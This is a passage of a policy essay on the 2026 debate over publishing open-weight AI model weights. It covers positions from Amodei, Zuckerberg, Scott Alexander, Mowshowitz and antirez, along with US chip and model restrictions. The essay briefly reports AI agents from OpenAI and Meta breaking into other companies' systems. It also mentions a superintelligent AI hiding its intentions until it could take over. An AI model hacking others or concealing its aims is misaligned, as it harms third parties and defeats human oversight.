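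Both reasons had recent examples. Hugging Face had just used an open model to investigate an attack after hosted models refused. In June, every Fable 5 customer had lost access to the model at once. Willison (2026) thought in *Open letters about AI development* that this loss made the signatories' fear of government restrictions reasonable.

The weakest part of the letter is its analogy with open-source software. A programmer can read source code, find the fault and publish a repair that most users will want to install. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way, and a criminal who benefits from the fault will keep the faulty version. Mowshowitz makes much the same objection in *AI #179 Part 2*. The letter also sets no level of ability above which publication would be unwise. It asks for protections against "real and demonstrated harms", but protections against a biological weapon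 would need to be in place before it had caused any harm.

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful. Cloud companies and start-ups gain in similar ways. Mowshowitz quotes critics who asked when Nvidia would publish its CUDA software and Microsoft would open up Windows. At least seven of the signatories, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, had been launch partners for Mythos Preview. They knew how useful a strong model was to defenders, but Anthropic had given them access to one without publishing its weights.

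OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open weights around the same time. OpenAI said it wanted openness within a national framework but didn't explain how that would work. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI gave up little by signing it.

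### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of the dangers that worried him most. The first is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than America's and uses them for lasting military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its models in secret and never publish them. The second is that someone uses a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which a legitimate American business is unlikely to do.

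He also proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei's best argument is about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, using materials that are easy to get. Defence would take years even in the best case, as vaccines against Covid-19 showed. If he is right, having the same model would do little to help defenders. He presents this as a question for tests to settle, and objects to the letter because its signatories assume the answer.

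The proposal depends heavily on China's cooperation. Amodei admits that testing has to be global to be effective, and hopes China will take part because biological weapons threaten it too. Until China takes part, an attacker can download a Chinese model that nobody was required to test.

Amodei also doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails. Anthropic could put Fable 5 on sale by adding filters, but a developer can't enforce filters on published weights. A single standard for both kinds of model could therefore let many closed models through and stop the equivalent open ones. He may well think that is right, but it is closer to a ban on the strongest open models than his statement suggests.

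His case for chip controls rests on the claim that China can't build stronger models than America without American chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak (2026) interviewed experts whose views were more mixed. The economist Haishi Li expects the controls to slow Chinese AI companies but to give Chinese chipmakers their whole home market. Paul Triolo, a policy consultant, thinks those chipmakers may begin to catch up with demand in 2027. The controls could therefore work for some years but also speed up the growth of China's chip industry, which would make the controls useless.

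Anthropic would gain commercially from all three measures, because they would hold back cheaper competitors or raise their costs. The Times reported that Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is consistent with Amodei's denial, since restricting particular companies is not the same as banning open weights, but it shows that the company was asking for more than tests.

### Zuckerberg's essay

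On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay warning against leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. The same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American developers, so that the best open models would be American.

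A year earlier he had written that superintelligence would require Meta to be careful about what it released. The two positions are compatible, since Meta could release its best product and hold back a stronger model. But his emphasis had shifted from the danger of the models themselves to the danger of a few people controlling them.

Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The incident is a reason to distrust closed development, but it also makes it awkward to promise to give a stronger model away.

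The technology blogger Jeremy Daly attacked the main premise of Zuckerberg's essay, that the choice is between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Daly listed other options, such as independent audits, liability for harm and public funding of research. Publishing the weights would also not give others Meta's data centres or its billions of users.

Nolan suggests that Meta had little revenue from models to lose and may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

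Others wanted American open models for the sake of safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US should make safer open models a national priority so that China doesn't supply the whole world. That would help careful users, but a criminal will pick whichever model has the fewest restrictions, and releasing a safer American model doesn't make the less restricted ones unavailable.

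### Waiting for a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but he wouldn't try to ban them yet. He thinks the public hates preparing for a threat and overreacts once it has hurt someone, so campaigning for early action wastes political support unless acting after the first harm would be too late.

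He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI passes that test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking fails it, because if criminals used open weights to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. If defenders cope, people will have kept AI that is their own property, which he thinks could matter a great deal if most work comes to depend on AI.

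Bioterrorism is a harder case for him. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a ban.

Alexander concedes the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two levels. The chance of this depends heavily on how fast AI improves, as some invented figures show. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose serious attempts come once every two years on average. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the chance of no attempt in between is about 22 per cent. If it doubles every month, the chance is 69 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would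 probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. But even twice as many attempts would reduce the 69 per cent only to 47 per cent.

Another problem, which he doesn't discuss, is that a late ban stops the next release but leaves the model that caused the harm in circulation. The plan works only if the weights already public by then can't be used to cause far worse harm.

One incident provides a little evidence about how people react. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). American politicians responded with proposals to keep Chinese models out of government, and the White House continued to support open weights. Perhaps the harm was too small or too far away. Alexander may also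 overrate how quickly governments act.

He has no model to sell, but he does have a political stake. He belongs to the loose movement of people who fear superintelligence, and he wants to save its goodwill for urgent causes.

### Releases and leaks

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks published frontier weights cannot be made safe, because anyone can remove the developer's safeguards. Amodei is less certain, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

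Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that smaller disasters will probably come first if progress isn't too sudden. He doubts that people will respond to them, because the attack on Hugging Face changed so little. His best argument appeals to freedom, as supporters of open weights usually do. He argues that withholding dangerous weights could leave everyone much freer, because once the weights are public, a government can prevent misuse only by watching the people who might run them.

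He prefers to give researchers who need to look inside a model supervised access to the weights, without letting them download a copy. That would still carry some risk of a leak, and it would not help a hospital that wants to run its own model.

At the end of July he expected open models to match Mythos Preview at hacking within a year. It seems to have taken about two months. The House committee reports that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits by itself, and that anyone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee doesn't name the developer, which may be a competitor of Zhipu's. The committee concludes that a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. But September was five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, within the range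 of four to seven months that AISI had already measured.

Mowshowitz's position is weakest on how capable a model must be before its weights should not be published. He accepts publication of weaker models, and admits that the level at which publication becomes intolerable has proved higher than he expected. His current estimate of that level may also be too low.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, also thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company while its staff are testing a new model, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Open models usually come out after testing, and after similar models have been on sale for a while. One person with access can leak a closed model, which is only a few terabytes.

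He is right that a company's strongest and least tested model is normally one it hasn't released. But a leak may never happen, or may give the weights to only one thief, whereas publication is certain. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of leaking (an invented figure), the leak would have to do more than 20 times as much harm as publishing a weaker model to be the greater danger. That is possible if the unreleased model is far stronger. Either way, better security inside laboratories doesn't make publication safer.

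Sanfilippo also argues that developers can leave dangerous biology out of an open model's training data, and that users couldn't put it back because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bengio and colleagues were less reassured, because a user can give the model a textbook. For the laboratories, Sanfilippo proposes an international safety body that governments recognise, so that no company judges its own model. Redis, the company built around his database, signed the July letter.

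### What the United States has done since

In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models and can't be read as restricting open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut down the models they host, but Mowshowitz points out that it can't apply to open weights either.

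As of mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Most government activity has concerned chips and the models the government itself uses.

| Measure | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models across the federal government (China FIREWALL Act) | 1 October | Bill introduced |
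| Ban on Chinese models, and models derived from them, in the Defense Department | Autumn | Part of the Senate's defence bill |
| Licences for chips sold to data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | 16 November | Rule issued |
| Duty on American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models | November | Under consideration |
| Three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | 3 December | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |

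The November rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Amodei had called chip controls the most direct answer to his main worry, but the government has been inconsistent about them. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 powerful, though not top-of-the-range, chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Not all approvals led to sales, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the controls were now sufficient. Two weeks later, Eastland's *US Congress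 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the three stricter bills to the defence package.

Anthropic acted against distillation without waiting for the government. In October it said that new defences had cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, but had also lost it some revenue and caused some disruption for honest customers. David Sacks, who had accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition, suggested that such defences made intervention less necessary.

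The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further. On 20 November they recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. Their best argument is that dependence on Chinese models could be hard to reverse. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks, and models are harder to trace than that equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products. Anysphere, for example, built the main model of its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot.

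The chairs also cite the South Korean breaches as a warning, but this argument fails because the attacker ran the DeepSeek model, so it made no difference which models the banks used. A ban on government use can protect agencies from hidden faults in Chinese software, but it doesn't stop attackers from using Chinese models, as Amodei had said in July. American developers would profit from the protected market and from the extra computing power that the chairs want the government to help them get.

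The White House still supports open weights. *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that President Trump and Vice-President Vance personally intervened in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang in November. People familiar with the matter said the two men did so partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open models.

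### What measurement could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. If Amodei is right about chips and distillation, Chinese open models should fall further behind now that chips are harder to get and distillation is harder to do. A gap that stays between two and seven months through 2027 would count against him. A wider gap would be weaker evidence in his favour, because American companies might simply have sped up.

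Researchers could also test whether open models help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. They could compare how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, and how quickly organisations repair them, before and after a release such as Zhipu's. To check the letter's claim that a model is safer when many people examine it, they could count the faults outsiders find in open and closed models. They could also count how many copies in use ever receive the fixes.

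Nobody can safely run the decisive experiment in biology, but a laboratory can measure how much a model helps people with harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. It can also test whether a model trained without the relevant science performs as well as one trained with it once users supply the papers. The results would bear directly on the disagreement between Amodei and Sanfilippo, although no experiment can show in advance whether a small disaster will precede a large one.

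Whether publication spreads power is also partly a factual question, since economists can measure its effect on prices and market shares. Alexander observes that people who download a model today can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. If that continues, open weights will protect customers from their suppliers much better than they protect the public from whoever builds the next model.

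Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about values, which measurement cannot settle. Suppose everyone accepted that publishing a certain model would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 to 2 per cent and lower the chance of lasting domination by a few companies or a government from 10 to 7 per cent (invented figures). Someone who considers the attack less than three times as bad as the domination should then favour publication, while someone who considers it more than three times as bad should oppose it.

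People also disagree about who should make that judgement. Sanfilippo objects most to a few chief executives making it for everyone when nobody chose them to. The letter's signatories would leave much of it to developers and their customers. Amodei would leave much of it to mandatory tests, though somebody would still have to set the pass mark. Mowshowitz and Alexander both expect governments to take over eventually, because no state will let private individuals threaten it as another state could.
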